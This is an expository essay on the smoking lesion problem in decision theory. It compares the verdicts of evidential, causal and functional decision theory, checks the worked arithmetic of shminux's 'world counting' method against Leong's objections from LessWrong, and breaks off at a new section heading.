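# Functional decision theory and the smoking lesion: does breaking the link from lesion to choice count as world counting?

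## What is the smoking lesion problem, and how do three decision theories answer it?

The smoking lesion problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a person should choose given what she believes and wants. In the story, smoking is harmless. Smokers still die of lung cancer far more often than other people, because a lesion (an area of damaged tissue) both inclines people to smoke and gives them cancer. Someone who knows this, but doesn't know whether she has the lesion, must decide whether to smoke.

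Most philosophers who discuss the case think that she should smoke, since abstaining would not protect her. It is harder to say what is wrong with the opposite argument, that her smoking would be strong evidence that she has the lesion and hence that she will die. Around 1980, philosophers used the case mainly to argue against one theory of rational choice and for another. It has since become a test for a newer theory, functional decision theory (FDT), which *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) presents as an improvement on both.

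### The story and its payoffs

Yudkowsky and Soares attach numbers to the story. Of the people with the lesion, 99% develop an invariably fatal lung cancer; of the people without it, 1% do. The agent (the person choosing) can neither observe the lesion nor do anything about it. Smoking brings her a benefit worth $1,000, which she gets even if she dies soon afterwards, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000 to her. The dollars stand in for utility, the number that measures how much she values an outcome. Things can then turn out in four ways:

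| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Refrain | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Smoking comes out $1,000 ahead in either column, so decision theorists say that it "dominates" not smoking. But dominance alone does not settle what to do, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. His mistake is to treat passing and failing as fixed when studying affects which of them happens. The smoker seems to be in a better position because, by stipulation, smoking has no effect on cancer.

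The smoking lesion problem grew out of a 1970s debate. In 1972 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested, in a letter to David Lewis, that an agent should weigh her acts by what would happen if she performed them, rather than by what performing them would indicate. Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978) developed this suggestion and brought it to a wider public. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the smoking lesion to Brian Skyrms, who published his own version of the causal approach in 1980. The problem's name varied for a while. *Rational Decision Theory*, a 1983 dissertation from the University of Illinois at Chicago, lists "Fisher's smoking gene problem" among the well-known counterexamples of the time.

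Another of those counterexamples, Newcomb's problem, is older and more famous than the smoking lesion, and nearly every discussion of the lesion includes it. Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent stands before a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already filled the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. The payoffs match the table above exactly if "full box" replaces "no cancer" and "take both boxes" replaces "smoke". Gibbard and Harper concluded from this that a rational agent must treat the two cases alike, and so must either smoke and take both boxes or refrain and take one.

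### Evidential and causal decision theory

All three theories tell an agent to maximise expected utility. For each act, she lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the utility of each by its probability *if she performs the act*, and adds up the results. The theories disagree about what "if" means in this calculation.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads it as ordinary conditional probability. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it, so she picks the act *a* that maximises

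> Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

where *o* ranges over the outcomes, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome given the act, that is, the probability of both together divided by the probability of the act. In effect she asks which act she would be happiest to learn that she had performed. In Newcomb's problem one-boxing would be excellent news, because it would mean that the opaque box is almost certainly full, so she takes one box. In the smoking lesion, smoking would be terrible news, and on the usual reading of the theory she refrains. (Some defenders of EDT deny this and appeal to the "tickle defence", on which an agent who has already noticed her desire to smoke learns nothing further from smoking.)

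Critics of EDT object that conditional probabilities measure evidence, and one event can be evidence of another without influencing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that it will land heads next time, though the first toss doesn't affect the second. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. Given that she took the $1, she probably had a reason; perhaps a strange man nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But what would have happened if she had taken the $1 *instead* of the $100 is a different question, and the answer is that she would have been poorer.

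Causal decision theory (CDT) takes that second question as the right one. The agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. There are several ways to write this down. The one that Yudkowsky and Soares use comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and relies on a causal model, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. On this version the agent maximises

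> Σ P(o | do(a)) · U(o)

The symbol "do" marks an intervention, in which she sets the variable for her act, cuts the arrows that lead into it, and updates only the variables downstream of it. Cancer is not downstream of smoking, so its probability is the same whether she sets her act to "smoke" or to "refrain". She therefore smokes, because smoking is worth an extra $1,000 to her. Likewise, she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since nothing she does now can change what the predictor put in the box.

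The same verdict can be reached without the diagrams. Egan (2005), in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, derives it from an older formula of Lewis's, in which the agent weighs each hypothesis about what causes what by how likely she thinks it is, without first supposing that she has chosen a particular act. Egan goes on to argue that CDT fails in other cases, but he has no doubts about its verdict on the smoking lesion. He invites any reader who does to set theory aside and ask whether she would feel irrational for smoking.

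### Functional decision theory and subjunctive dependence

Functional decision theory (FDT) suits someone who thinks it right both to smoke and to take one box, since neither evidential nor causal decision theory endorses both choices. FDT treats an agent's way of deciding as a mathematical function, a fixed rule that takes beliefs and goals as input and returns an act. The agent's brain computes this function, and other things may also compute it or contain a model of it. Levinstein and Soares (2020) write in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that FDT agents consider which output of their decision function would have the best outcome, while a causal decision theorist considers which physical act would.

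Functional decision theory relies on subjunctive dependence, in which two things vary together because both depend on the output of the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares explain it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each working out 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other will too, although no signal passes between them and they may differ completely in design. A cosmic ray might corrupt one of them, but the inference is still a good one because both compute the same sum. It would be just as good if the calculators were built by civilisations that had never met.

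Many correlations are not cases of subjunctive dependence. Suppose a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. Ordinary causation, however, is a special case of subjunctive dependence. When a scribe in Paris copies down whatever the calculator displays, her notes depend on its output both causally and subjunctively.

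An agent who follows FDT chooses the output of her decision function that would have the best results, letting everything that depends on that output vary with it. She maximises

> Σ P(o | do(FDT = a)) · U(o)

where "FDT" inside the brackets is a variable in her model of the world, standing for what her own decision function returns on the inputs she actually has. The formula differs from the causal one only in where the intervention falls. The causal decision theorist intervenes on her bodily act. The functional decision theorist intervenes on the output of the function, and anything else that depends on that output changes with it.

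In Newcomb's problem, the prediction changes with the output of the agent's decision function, because the predictor used an accurate model of her reasoning. She cannot coherently imagine her function returning "take both" while the predictor's model of it returned "take one", so she takes one box. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, this does not hold for the lesion, because a tumour does not model anyone's reasoning. The agent imagines the same probability *p* of cancer whether she smokes or refrains, and she smokes.

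| | Smoking lesion | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| EDT (usual reading) | Refrain | Take one box |
| CDT | Smoke | Take both boxes |
| FDT | Smoke | Take one box |

The bottom row is a large part of FDT's appeal, and it requires the right model of what depends on what. Yudkowsky and Soares take that model as given, and they concede that nobody yet knows how to infer subjunctive dependencies from observation, as Pearl's methods do for causal ones. The verdict "smoke" therefore rests on the judgement that nothing about the lesion depends on the output of the agent's decision function.

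### Two links in the story

The lesion causes cancer (the lesion-to-cancer link) and makes smoking more likely (the lesion-to-choice link). Smoking and cancer go together in the population only because both links are in place. Removing the lesion-to-cancer link would make the lesion harmless. If the lesion-to-choice link were removed instead, people with the lesion would smoke no more than anyone else, so smoking would not be evidence of cancer. The evidential argument for refraining would then have no basis, and all the theories would agree that she should smoke.

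Everyone in the debate keeps the link from lesion to cancer. The link from lesion to choice is harder to handle, because the choice is what the agent is trying to settle. When she compares smoking with refraining, she treats both acts as open to her and holds her chance of having the lesion fixed. In the story, however, the lesion influences which act she will perform. These may or may not be compatible, but an answer that drops the lesion-to-choice link without saying so removes the source of the problem.

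### Version A and Version B

The standard statements of the problem are vague about how the lesion influences the choice. Yudkowsky and Soares write that it "causes those afflicted with it to love smoking", which naturally suggests that people without the lesion do not love smoking. In this reading, Version A, only people with the lesion enjoy it. The pseudonymous writer shminux read the problem this way in a 2018 post on the forum LessWrong, *Decisions are not about changing the world*, giving people without the lesion no utility from smoking while admitting that the problem does not specify this.

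Version A is hard to reconcile with the rest of the problem statement, which gives the agent $1,000 worth of utility from smoking unconditionally. If only people with the lesion enjoy smoking, and she knows that she would enjoy it, she can infer that she has the lesion, but the problem assumes that she can't tell. Yudkowsky and Soares face this difficulty when they formalise the problem later in their paper. They keep Version A, giving people without the lesion a slight distaste for smoking (worth minus $1), and avoid the inference by making the agent ignorant of her own preferences. They agree that this is contrived, and end by calling the whole problem "badly confused".

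Many other discussions assume something simpler. In Egan's version, a woman named Susan knows of a condition that "tends to cause both smoking and cancer". She would rather smoke than not, whether or not she gets cancer, and Egan does not tie that preference to the condition. This fits Version B, in which everyone enjoys smoking and the lesion makes smoking more frequent. Susan can know her own tastes without knowing whether she has the lesion. But the lesion must then influence smoking by some route other than people's tastes, and the story does not include one. That differs from Version A, where two people who reason in the same way can still act differently because they want different things.

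Some definite figures make it easier to see what each theory does with the problem. Let half the population have the lesion, in either version. In Version B, let 90% of the people with the lesion smoke and 10% of the people without it. The cancer rates stay at 99% and 1%. In a population of 10,000, Version B then gives:

| | Smokers | Smokers with cancer | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
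| With the lesion | 4,500 | 4,455 | 500 | 495 |
| Without the lesion | 500 | 5 | 4,500 | 45 |
| Everyone | 5,000 | 4,460 | 5,000 | 540 |

Smoking looks deadly in the bottom row, where 89.2% of smokers get cancer against 10.8% of non-smokers. It looks harmless in the other two rows, since people with the lesion get cancer at a rate of 99% whether or not they smoke, and people without it at a rate of 1%. An agent who refrains on evidential grounds relies on the bottom row. One who smokes on causal or functional grounds relies on the rows above it, because she thinks she is already in one of them and her choice will not move her to the other.

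Both readings of the table assume that its first column is right, with 4,500 smokers who have the lesion and only 500 who don't. But if everyone in the population follows FDT, has the same tastes and information, and concludes "smoke", then all 10,000 smoke and the lesion makes no difference to anyone's choice. Chris Leong raised roughly this objection when shminux quoted the 2018 post in a later LessWrong discussion, and it applies well beyond that post. In the story, the lesion makes smoking more likely, so the question is whether "smoke" follows from the problem as stated or only from an altered problem in which the lesion no longer affects the choice.

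## What is world counting, and can it settle the choice by itself?

World counting is the method shminux proposed in his 2018 post to replace evidential, causal and functional decision theory. Someone using it lists the possible worlds consistent with a problem, gives each a probability and a utility, and compares the totals for each act. Shminux thinks this is enough to solve the smoking lesion and most of the other puzzles that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, without asking what causes what. Leong objects that shminux gets his answer to the smoking lesion by altering the problem before counting. Whether this objection is fair depends on where the probabilities come from.

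### Deciding as finding out which world is actual

The method grew out of a view about free will. Physical laws govern the brain like everything else, and from this shminux infers that nobody changes the world by making a decision. In his view, people who feel they are deciding are finding out which possible world they have been living in. He compares a person making a decision to a passenger in an invisible car. She keeps updating her map as the scenery comes into view, and because her guesses about the road ahead are usually right, she thinks she is steering.

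Several commenters thought this went too far. One pointed out that steering wheels do steer cars, and that the everyday sense of "decide" involves no magic. But a reader can reject the metaphysics and still want to count worlds, since the counting is supposed to be independent of it.

World counting can settle the choice by itself in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where two people who know that they reason identically must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and her twin gets nothing. On shminux's count there are only two worlds, one where both cooperate and one where both defect. He thinks a world where the twins choose differently is as impossible as one where 1 = 2. Each act is therefore possible in only one world, so a twin only has to compare $1,000,000 with $1,000. (The same goes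 for Newcomb's problem if the predictor is perfect.) But shminux still had to decide which worlds to count. Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that the twins' decisions are causally independent, which a causal decision theorist would consider the most important sentence in the problem, but shminux discards it as "meaningless verbal fluff".

The choice is less simple when an act leaves several worlds open. Another puzzle in the post concerns an absent-minded driver who passes two intersections, can't tell them apart, and can't remember whether he has already passed one. Exiting at the first is worth 0, exiting at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The post lists three worlds with these utilities, but the driver can't just pick the best one, because he gets 0 if he always exits and 1 if he always continues. He can get 4 only by luck, for instance by letting a random device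 decide at each intersection. If he continues with probability c each time, his expected payoff is 4c(1 − c) + c², which reaches its maximum of 4/3 at c = 2/3. The three utilities alone aren't enough to work this out.

In the comments, shminux granted something close to this. A commenter had given him a game in which two players choose x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. The first player receives 9x₂ − x₁ and the second receives 10x₁ − x₂. He listed the four possible worlds and their payoffs, then said that he would need to know more about the players to give the worlds probabilities. He added that counting worlds was "descriptive, not prescriptive" and that he wasn't proposing a decision theory. The commenter had already told him that nobody knew how to formally specify the enumeration of worlds.

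Still, the post contains an answer to whether the agent should smoke. Getting that answer requires giving each world in the smoking lesion a weight.

### The eight worlds of the smoking lesion

There are eight worlds because the agent may or may not smoke, may or may not have the lesion, and may or may not get cancer. As he adopts Version A, shminux gives people without the lesion nothing for smoking. By an oversight he also gave them nothing for escaping cancer, which should be worth $1,000,000 to anyone. On those assumptions the utilities are as follows, next to the cancer rates that Yudkowsky and Soares supply:

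| Act | Lesion | Cancer | Utility in the post | Corrected utility | Rate among people with the same lesion status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | Yes | Yes | $1,000 | $1,000 | 99% |
| Smoke | Yes | No | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 | 1% |
| Smoke | No | Yes | $0 | $0 | 1% |
| Smoke | No | No | $0 | $1,000,000 | 99% |
| Refrain | Yes | Yes | $0 | $0 | 99% |
| Refrain | Yes | No | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 1% |
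| Refrain | No | Yes | $0 | $0 | 1% |
| Refrain | No | No | $0 | $1,000,000 | 99% |

In the worlds with the lesion, smoking is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, and refraining is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. In the uncorrected version, the worlds without the lesion add nothing to either total, so shminux concludes that an agent who "decides" to smoke has the higher expected utility.

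Two readers of the post noticed the missing million. One of them also noticed that the probabilities didn't add up to 1. The only figures available are the rates in the last column, and the four rates for each act add up to 2. Fixing this requires the probability of the lesion itself, which Yudkowsky and Soares leave open and shminux left out. The reader thought that including it would hardly affect the comparison, since he took the whole point of the problem to be that the lesion is equally likely whether or not the agent smokes. He was right about the comparison if the lesion is equally likely either way, but anyone who refrains from smoking on evidential grounds will deny that it is.

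In the post, shminux also says that the analysis would be the same if there were no lesion and the desire to smoke caused cancer directly, or if cancer caused the desire, because all that counts is the 99% correlation between the desire and the disease. But the evidential argument for refraining concerns the *act* of smoking, and someone can have the *desire* without smoking.

### Leong's complaint

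In December 2019 Leong published a LessWrong post comparing the smoking lesion with Newcomb's problem. He asked why people imagine some links broken more readily than others. This seemed needlessly convoluted to shminux, who replied that the useful calculation was straightforward and pasted in the passage from his own post.

Leong couldn't make sense of the table and asked why everyone who smoked didn't gain $1,000. In reply, shminux said that only people with the lesion love smoking. The interesting worlds were the ones where smoking adds utility, and an agent without the lesion had no reason to consider it. Leong said that this was not the usual interpretation. *Smoking Lesion*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, gives him some support. In it, the agent prefers smoking to not smoking whether or not she gets cancer, with no exception for agents without the lesion. Leong also asked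 why shminux would include worlds in the table only to put zeros in them. They were included for completeness, but shminux agreed that he "should have put the missing million there", though he didn't think that it affected the result.

Leong's main point was that smoking goes with a higher chance of the lesion, and hence of cancer, yet the calculation left this out. He suspected some "implicit normalisation" and asked for the exact process. He had carelessly written that smoking *increases* the chance of the lesion, and when shminux objected that it does not, Leong explained that he had meant a correlation. Shminux agreed that the desire to smoke is correlated with cancer through the common cause, but Leong had asked about people who smoke, not people who want to. Shminux added that if people without the lesion also enjoyed smoking, the worlds he had set aside would become relevant, and one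 could assign the probabilities and utilities "as appropriate".

Leong replied that an agent who follows FDT should regard herself as one of a class of agents who all choose alike, which conflicts with the statement that the lesion affects how likely they are to smoke. He thought that he and shminux had both avoided this conflict by breaking the link from lesion to choice. Leong had done so by openly reinterpreting the problem, but shminux claimed only to be counting worlds, and Leong argued that someone who really counts worlds ought to see the link in the count. He concluded that shminux's method must involve some "preprocessing" before the counting starts, and that it "doesn't match the label on the tin".

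This puzzled shminux, who replied that one might as well call Newcomb's problem badly defined, and that surely only one decision in the smoking lesion has the highest expected utility. When Leong repeated the charge about a different problem, shminux answered that, unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, he tried to write out every assumption.

### The check-up in the cosmic ray problem

That problem was another of Yudkowsky and Soares's puzzles, the cosmic ray problem. An agent must take either $1 or $100. There is a vanishingly small probability that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she learns that this has happened, she must go to hospital for a $1,000 check-up.

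She should obviously take the $100, but the check-up can lead an agent who follows EDT to take the $1. Suppose she is certain that she is the sort of person who takes the $1. Taking the $100 would then mean that a cosmic ray was responsible, and that she will be $900 worse off after paying the hospital. Taking the $1 would mean that she is $1 better off. EDT judges each act by what it indicates, so she takes the $1, and her belief about herself turns out to be correct.

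In his post, shminux takes the story to mean that the agent *attempts* to take one of the sums, and with probability p she ends up with the other and realises it afterwards. Attempting to take the $100 is then worth 100(1 − p) + p dollars, and attempting to take the $1 is worth (1 − p) + 100p. The first is larger as long as p is below 50%.

This calculation leaves out the $1,000. Leong agreed that this was correct, but he wanted to know what justified it. According to shminux, a ray is equally likely whichever sum she attempts to take, so the cost has no bearing on the choice. Leong still wanted the general rule that allowed shminux to remove the $1,000, and he asked what would happen if the hospital charged $999 to an agent who chose the $1 and $1,000 to anyone else. He said that removing the check-up also removed the challenging part of the problem, so solving the rest achieved little.

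The arithmetic supports shminux. With the check-up included, the two attempts are worth 100 − 1,099p and 1 − 901p. The first exceeds the second by 99 − 198p, and the break-even point is 50%, both as before. The $1,000 cancels, so he needed no special rule for removing it. Leong's variation causes no difficulty either, because a world counter can include any costs in the table. If an agent who attempts to take the $1 pays only $999 after a ray, the difference becomes 99 − 199p and the break-even point falls to about 49.7%.

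But the cost cancels only because shminux sorted the worlds by what the agent attempts. If he had sorted them by which sum she ends up with, the answer would depend on what sort of person she takes herself to be. If she is again certain that she would attempt to take the $1, then every world in which she ends up with the $100 contains a cosmic ray, and the average for "takes the $100" is minus $900. Those worlds are just as possible as before. So, as Leong suspected, there was a step before the counting, and this choice of how to sort the worlds determined the answer.

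On the other hand, shminux took that step openly. He asked in the post what "the opposite of what she would have done otherwise" could mean and stated his interpretation. He did much the same with Parfit's hitchhiker, another puzzle in the post, in which a driver who is good at detecting lies offers a dying agent a lift in return for a promise to pay. He pointed out that the problem was missing a figure and said which value he would assume. "Hidden" is therefore the wrong word for his preprocessing in these two cases. For the smoking lesion, however, he stated an assumption about who enjoys smoking but did not state one about how likely the lesion is.

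### Three ways to weigh the same worlds

Version B is the better test of the charge because in it the agent's liking for cigarettes gives her no evidence about the lesion. The payoffs and the example population are the same as before, so the worlds and their utilities are fixed, but the weights still depend on how the agent treats the lesion in her reasoning.

She might use the probability of each world conditional on her act. In the example population, her probability of having the lesion is then 90% if she smokes and 10% if she refrains. Or she might keep it at 50%, the rate in the whole population, whichever act she is considering, because her choice can't give her a lesion or take one away. She might also count only the worlds in which she has the lesion, as shminux in effect did.

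| World | Utility | Conditional on the act | Lesion held at 50% | Lesion worlds only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke, lesion, cancer | $1,000 | 89.1% | 49.5% | 99% |
| Smoke, lesion, no cancer | $1,001,000 | 0.9% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Smoke, no lesion, cancer | $1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Smoke, no lesion, no cancer | $1,001,000 | 9.9% | 49.5% | 0% |
| Refrain, lesion, cancer | $0 | 9.9% | 49.5% | 99% |
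| Refrain, lesion, no cancer | $1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Refrain, no lesion, cancer | $0 | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Refrain, no lesion, no cancer | $1,000,000 | 89.1% | 49.5% | 0% |
| **Expected utility of smoking** | | **$109,000** | **$501,000** | **$11,000** |
| **Expected utility of refraining** | | **$892,000** | **$500,000** | **$10,000** |

With the same worlds and utilities, the expected utility of refraining is $783,000 higher than that of smoking when the worlds are weighted by conditional probabilities, but $1,000 lower under either of the other weightings. So shminux's remark that only one decision has the highest expected utility is true under each weighting, but it doesn't help an agent who has yet to choose a weighting.

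The result also doesn't depend on the lesion strongly influencing smoking. Having the lesion raises the chance of cancer by 98 percentage points, which costs the agent $980,000 in expectation. If the agent uses conditional probabilities, this outweighs the $1,000 benefit of smoking once the probability of having the lesion is more than about 0.1 percentage points (1,000/980,000) higher for smokers than for non-smokers. In the example, the gap is 80 points. If the probability of the lesion is instead held at 50%, the gap is zero by construction, however strongly the lesion influences smoking in the population.

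Taken literally, world counting seems to require conditional probabilities. A person who knows the population figures and nothing else about herself can give each of the eight worlds a probability, such as 44.55% for the world where she smokes, has the lesion and gets cancer. These probabilities add up to 1. To compare the acts, she multiplies each world's utility by its probability, then adds up the results separately for the worlds where she smokes and the worlds where she refrains. She then has to divide each sum by the probability of the act, since otherwise an act would look worse for being unlikely. This gives $109,000 for smoking and $892,000 for refraining. On Version B, then, Leong is right that someone who counts worlds ought to see the link.

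She could try to avoid probabilities by pairing the worlds off. For every world in which she refrains, there is one in which she smokes, with the same lesion status and the same cancer outcome, and it is $1,000 better. All four comparisons favour smoking. But this is the dominance argument again, and the student who thinks he may as well not study can pair off his worlds in the same way. The pairing is legitimate only if the agent may hold the lesion and the cancer fixed while she varies the act, and she can't work out from the list of worlds whether she may.

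Many people automatically hold the lesion fixed. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter described imagining two worlds, one where he has the lesion and one where he doesn't, with probabilities p and 1 − p. He doesn't need to know p, because smoking is the better choice whatever p is. This is also a way of counting worlds, but it inclined him to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Shminux takes one box there, so this can't be the rule that shminux follows everywhere.

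Philosophers who evaluate acts by looking at possible worlds usually treat the selection of worlds as part of the theory. Boris Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, holds that the merit of an option depends on how probable a good outcome is at worlds where the agent takes it and which match the actual world in every fact that her decision doesn't causally affect. Whether she has the lesion is such a fact, so this restriction favours smoking. Kment argues for the restriction, and he offers his account as an alternative to both EDT and CDT because he thinks each has cases that support it. A world counter who holds the lesion fixed also needs an argument for doing so, and it would have to appeal to causation or to a substitute for it.

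### What shminux did with the other four worlds

The $11,000 and $10,000 come from the worlds with the lesion, which in Version A are the only ones where smoking brings pleasure. When shminux told Leong that an agent without the lesion had no reason to consider smoking, he was treating the agent's interest in smoking as a sign that she has the lesion. In probability theory, this is called conditioning. The agent learns a fact and drops the worlds incompatible with it.

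Conditioning on the lesion leaves the link from lesion to choice intact. If someone cut the link, people with the lesion would be no more drawn to smoking than anyone else. In shminux's calculation they are still drawn to it, the agent is one of them, and shminux compares two things she might do about it. Leong was therefore mistaken to say that both he and shminux break the link. Only Leong's approach does, since it imagines the lesion's influence never reaching the brain. Because shminux's agent already knows she has the lesion, she can learn nothing more about it from her smoking, and in this respect shminux comes close to the tickle defence of EDT.

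This answers Leong's charge as stated, but it has the same difficulty as Version A, because an agent who can infer that she has the lesion is not in the position the problem describes. She will almost certainly get cancer and is deciding whether to enjoy a cigarette first. Nobody finds that decision puzzling, and EDT agrees with the other theories about it. shminux keeps the link from lesion to choice but gives up the agent's ignorance of her lesion, which the problem also requires.

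The $1,000,000 missing from shminux's table also matters more than he thought. He told Leong that it made no difference in this setup, which is true once the agent has set aside the worlds without the lesion. But suppose she keeps those worlds and uses conditional probabilities, with the smoking rates from Version B, so that a few people without the lesion smoke even though they get nothing out of it. With the zeros that shminux originally entered, smoking is worth more, at 0.9 × $11,000 = $9,900, compared with 0.1 × $10,000 = $1,000 for refraining. With the million restored, people without the lesion can expect $990,000 whatever they do. Refraining is then worth more, at $1,000 + 0.9 × $990,000 = $892,000, compared with $9,900 + 0.1 × $990,000 = $108,900 for smoking.

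So the correction reverses the verdict. The evidential reason for refraining is that non-smokers are mostly people without the lesion, who mostly live. A table that gives their survival no value leaves out that reason, whatever probabilities one uses. There is no sign that shminux intended this, but it may help explain why the smoking lesion looked so easy to him.

He might reply that dropping the worlds without the lesion is just what a world counter does with her evidence. But elsewhere in the post he keeps worlds that the agent's evidence rules out. In a puzzle called XOR blackmail, an agent has heard that her house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether it does, and sends her a letter if either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving it, or there are termites and she won't pay. She receives the letter. In the worlds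 where it arrives, agents who pay have no termites and lose $1,000, while agents who refuse have termites and lose $1,000,000. An agent who counted only these worlds would pay.

Yet shminux says that she should refuse. He includes the worlds where no letter comes, such as the one where an agent who would have paid has termites anyway, which he insists is easy to overlook. With these worlds included, refusing is better by $1,000 × (1 − p), where p is the probability of termites. He therefore keeps worlds that conflict with the agent having received the letter, although he excludes worlds that conflict with her liking for cigarettes.

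Shminux could make the two cases consistent by treating the lesion as he treats the termites, keeping all eight worlds and giving the lesion the same probability, say q, whether or not the agent smokes. In Version A smoking then wins by $1,000 × q, even with the missing million restored, and the agent doesn't need to know whether she has the lesion. But this weighting holds the lesion fixed and leaves out its influence on her choice, which is what Leong complained about. Shminux would also have to explain why lesions and termites stay fixed when the agent considers a different act, while a prediction of that act doesn't. Functional decision theorists explain this by subjunctive dependence, one of the notions he thought a world counter could do without.

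In Version B there is no pleasure to identify the people with the lesion, and shminux told Leong only to assign probabilities and utilities as appropriate. His own account of deciding suggests which probabilities to use. If an agent who decides to smoke is learning which world she lives in, she learns that it is one where she smokes, and she has the lesion in nine out of ten of those. One commenter replied to the post with a passage in which the philosopher Arif Ahmed says that an agent should see herself as choosing between worlds that differ in their pasts as well as their futures, a picture he thinks arises naturally from EDT. For a world counter who accepts it, smoking in Version B is worth $109,000 and refraining is worth $892,000, so she should refrain.

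## What is removed when a counterfactual cuts the link from lesion to choice?

A causal decision theorist also keeps the probability of the lesion the same whether she considers smoking or refraining, but she follows a general rule. To evaluate an act, she changes the act and its effects in her causal model and leaves everything else alone. This removes the lesion's influence on smoking from the calculation. Leong removes that influence differently, and he admits that his method contradicts the story. How much he concedes depends on whether he has changed the problem itself or only a model that the agent uses to compare her options.

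### Cutting the arrow into the act

In the causal graph of the smoking lesion, one arrow runs from the lesion to smoking and another from the lesion to cancer. Smoking and cancer each have an arrow to the agent's utility, and there is no arrow between smoking and cancer. On this graph, the probability of any combination of lesion, smoking and cancer is a product of three terms:

> P(lesion) × P(smoking | lesion) × P(cancer | lesion)

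In Version B's example population, 44.55% of people have the lesion, smoke and get cancer (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.99).

The middle term, P(smoking | lesion), is the link from lesion to choice. When the agent cuts the arrow into smoking, this term drops out and only P(lesion) × P(cancer | lesion) remains. Adding up the cases with and without the lesion gives a probability of cancer of 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 50%. The probability is the same if she sets her act to "refrain", because smoking appeared only in the deleted term, so smoking has the higher expected value by $1,000. If she conditioned on smoking instead, the middle term would stay, and smoking would count as evidence of the lesion.

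The cut is also temporary. A causal decision theorist's model includes the lesion's influence on smoking, and she suspends that influence only when she asks what would happen if she smoked or refrained. If a doctor used the same model to ask what would happen if he removed everyone's lesions, he would intervene on the lesion and leave both of its outgoing arrows in place. He would then expect smoking to fall from 50% to 10% and cancer from 50% to 1%. The causal decision theorist can accept this calculation as well as her own.

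### Smoking without the cut

Some causal decision theorists treat the intervention as an event in its own right. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern describes a version with a gene in place of the lesion and adds the agent's intervention to the graph as another cause of smoking. The intervention is independent of the gene, so learning that she has intervened to smoke gives the agent no information about her chance of cancer. She can then use ordinary conditional probabilities, as an evidential decision theorist would, and still smoke. The idea goes back to *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), in which Glymour and Meek argued that much of the dispute between causal and evidential decision theorists was misplaced. They thought it depended on whether one conditions on an event or on an action to bring that event about.

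The independence holds only if the agent doesn't already know whether she will smoke. Stern explains why with the example of a woman who eats lunch and dinner at restaurants with separate suppliers and then falls ill. Before she fell ill, she could infer nothing about the dinner from the state of the lunch. Now that she is ill, she should suspect the dinner more if she learns that the lunch was fine. In the same way, an agent with a reliable forecast that she will smoke could treat her own intervention as evidence about the gene.

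Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, doubts that suitable interventions are always available. His examples concern Newcomb's problem but also apply to the smoking lesion. If the lesion completely fixed whether a person smoked, nothing else would cause her smoking, so there would be no intervention to condition on. She could still weigh her options and choose. Where another cause exists, it may be a random electrical fluctuation in her muscles. The fluctuation would make her smoking independent of the lesion, but it isn't something she does.

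Schwarz also develops a point of Stern's about agents who are unsure of the probabilities. Suppose the agent is evenly divided between two hypotheses. On one, she has a 90% chance of intervening to smoke and a 90% chance of cancer; on the other, both chances are 10%. The two events are independent on each hypothesis. But if she conditions on intervening to smoke, the 90% hypothesis becomes nine times as probable as the other, and her probability of cancer rises from 50% to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If she conditions on intervening to refrain, it falls to 18%. Smoking and cancer are therefore correlated again, even though she has treated her options as interventions.

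To avoid this, the agent can weigh each causal hypothesis by how probable she now thinks it is, without letting the act she is considering change the weights. Schwarz points out that this is more or less the older theory of Lewis and Skyrms, and that it makes interventions redundant. In the smoking lesion problem, she gives 50% probability each to having the lesion and not having it. If she has it, smoking is worth $11,000 and refraining $10,000. If she doesn't, smoking is worth $991,000 and refraining $990,000. The averages are $501,000 for smoking and $500,000 for refraining, the same as with an intervention.

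In this calculation the agent never assumes that the lesion has no effect on her choice. She could add that the lesion, if she has it, makes her 90% likely to smoke, and the totals would stay the same, because once her lesion status is given, smoking is no further evidence about cancer. She leaves out only the evidence that smoking would give her about whether she has the lesion. Causal decision theory can therefore recommend smoking without denying the lesion-to-choice link, even for the sake of argument, though it must deny that this evidence is a reason to refrain.

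### Leong's missing hormones

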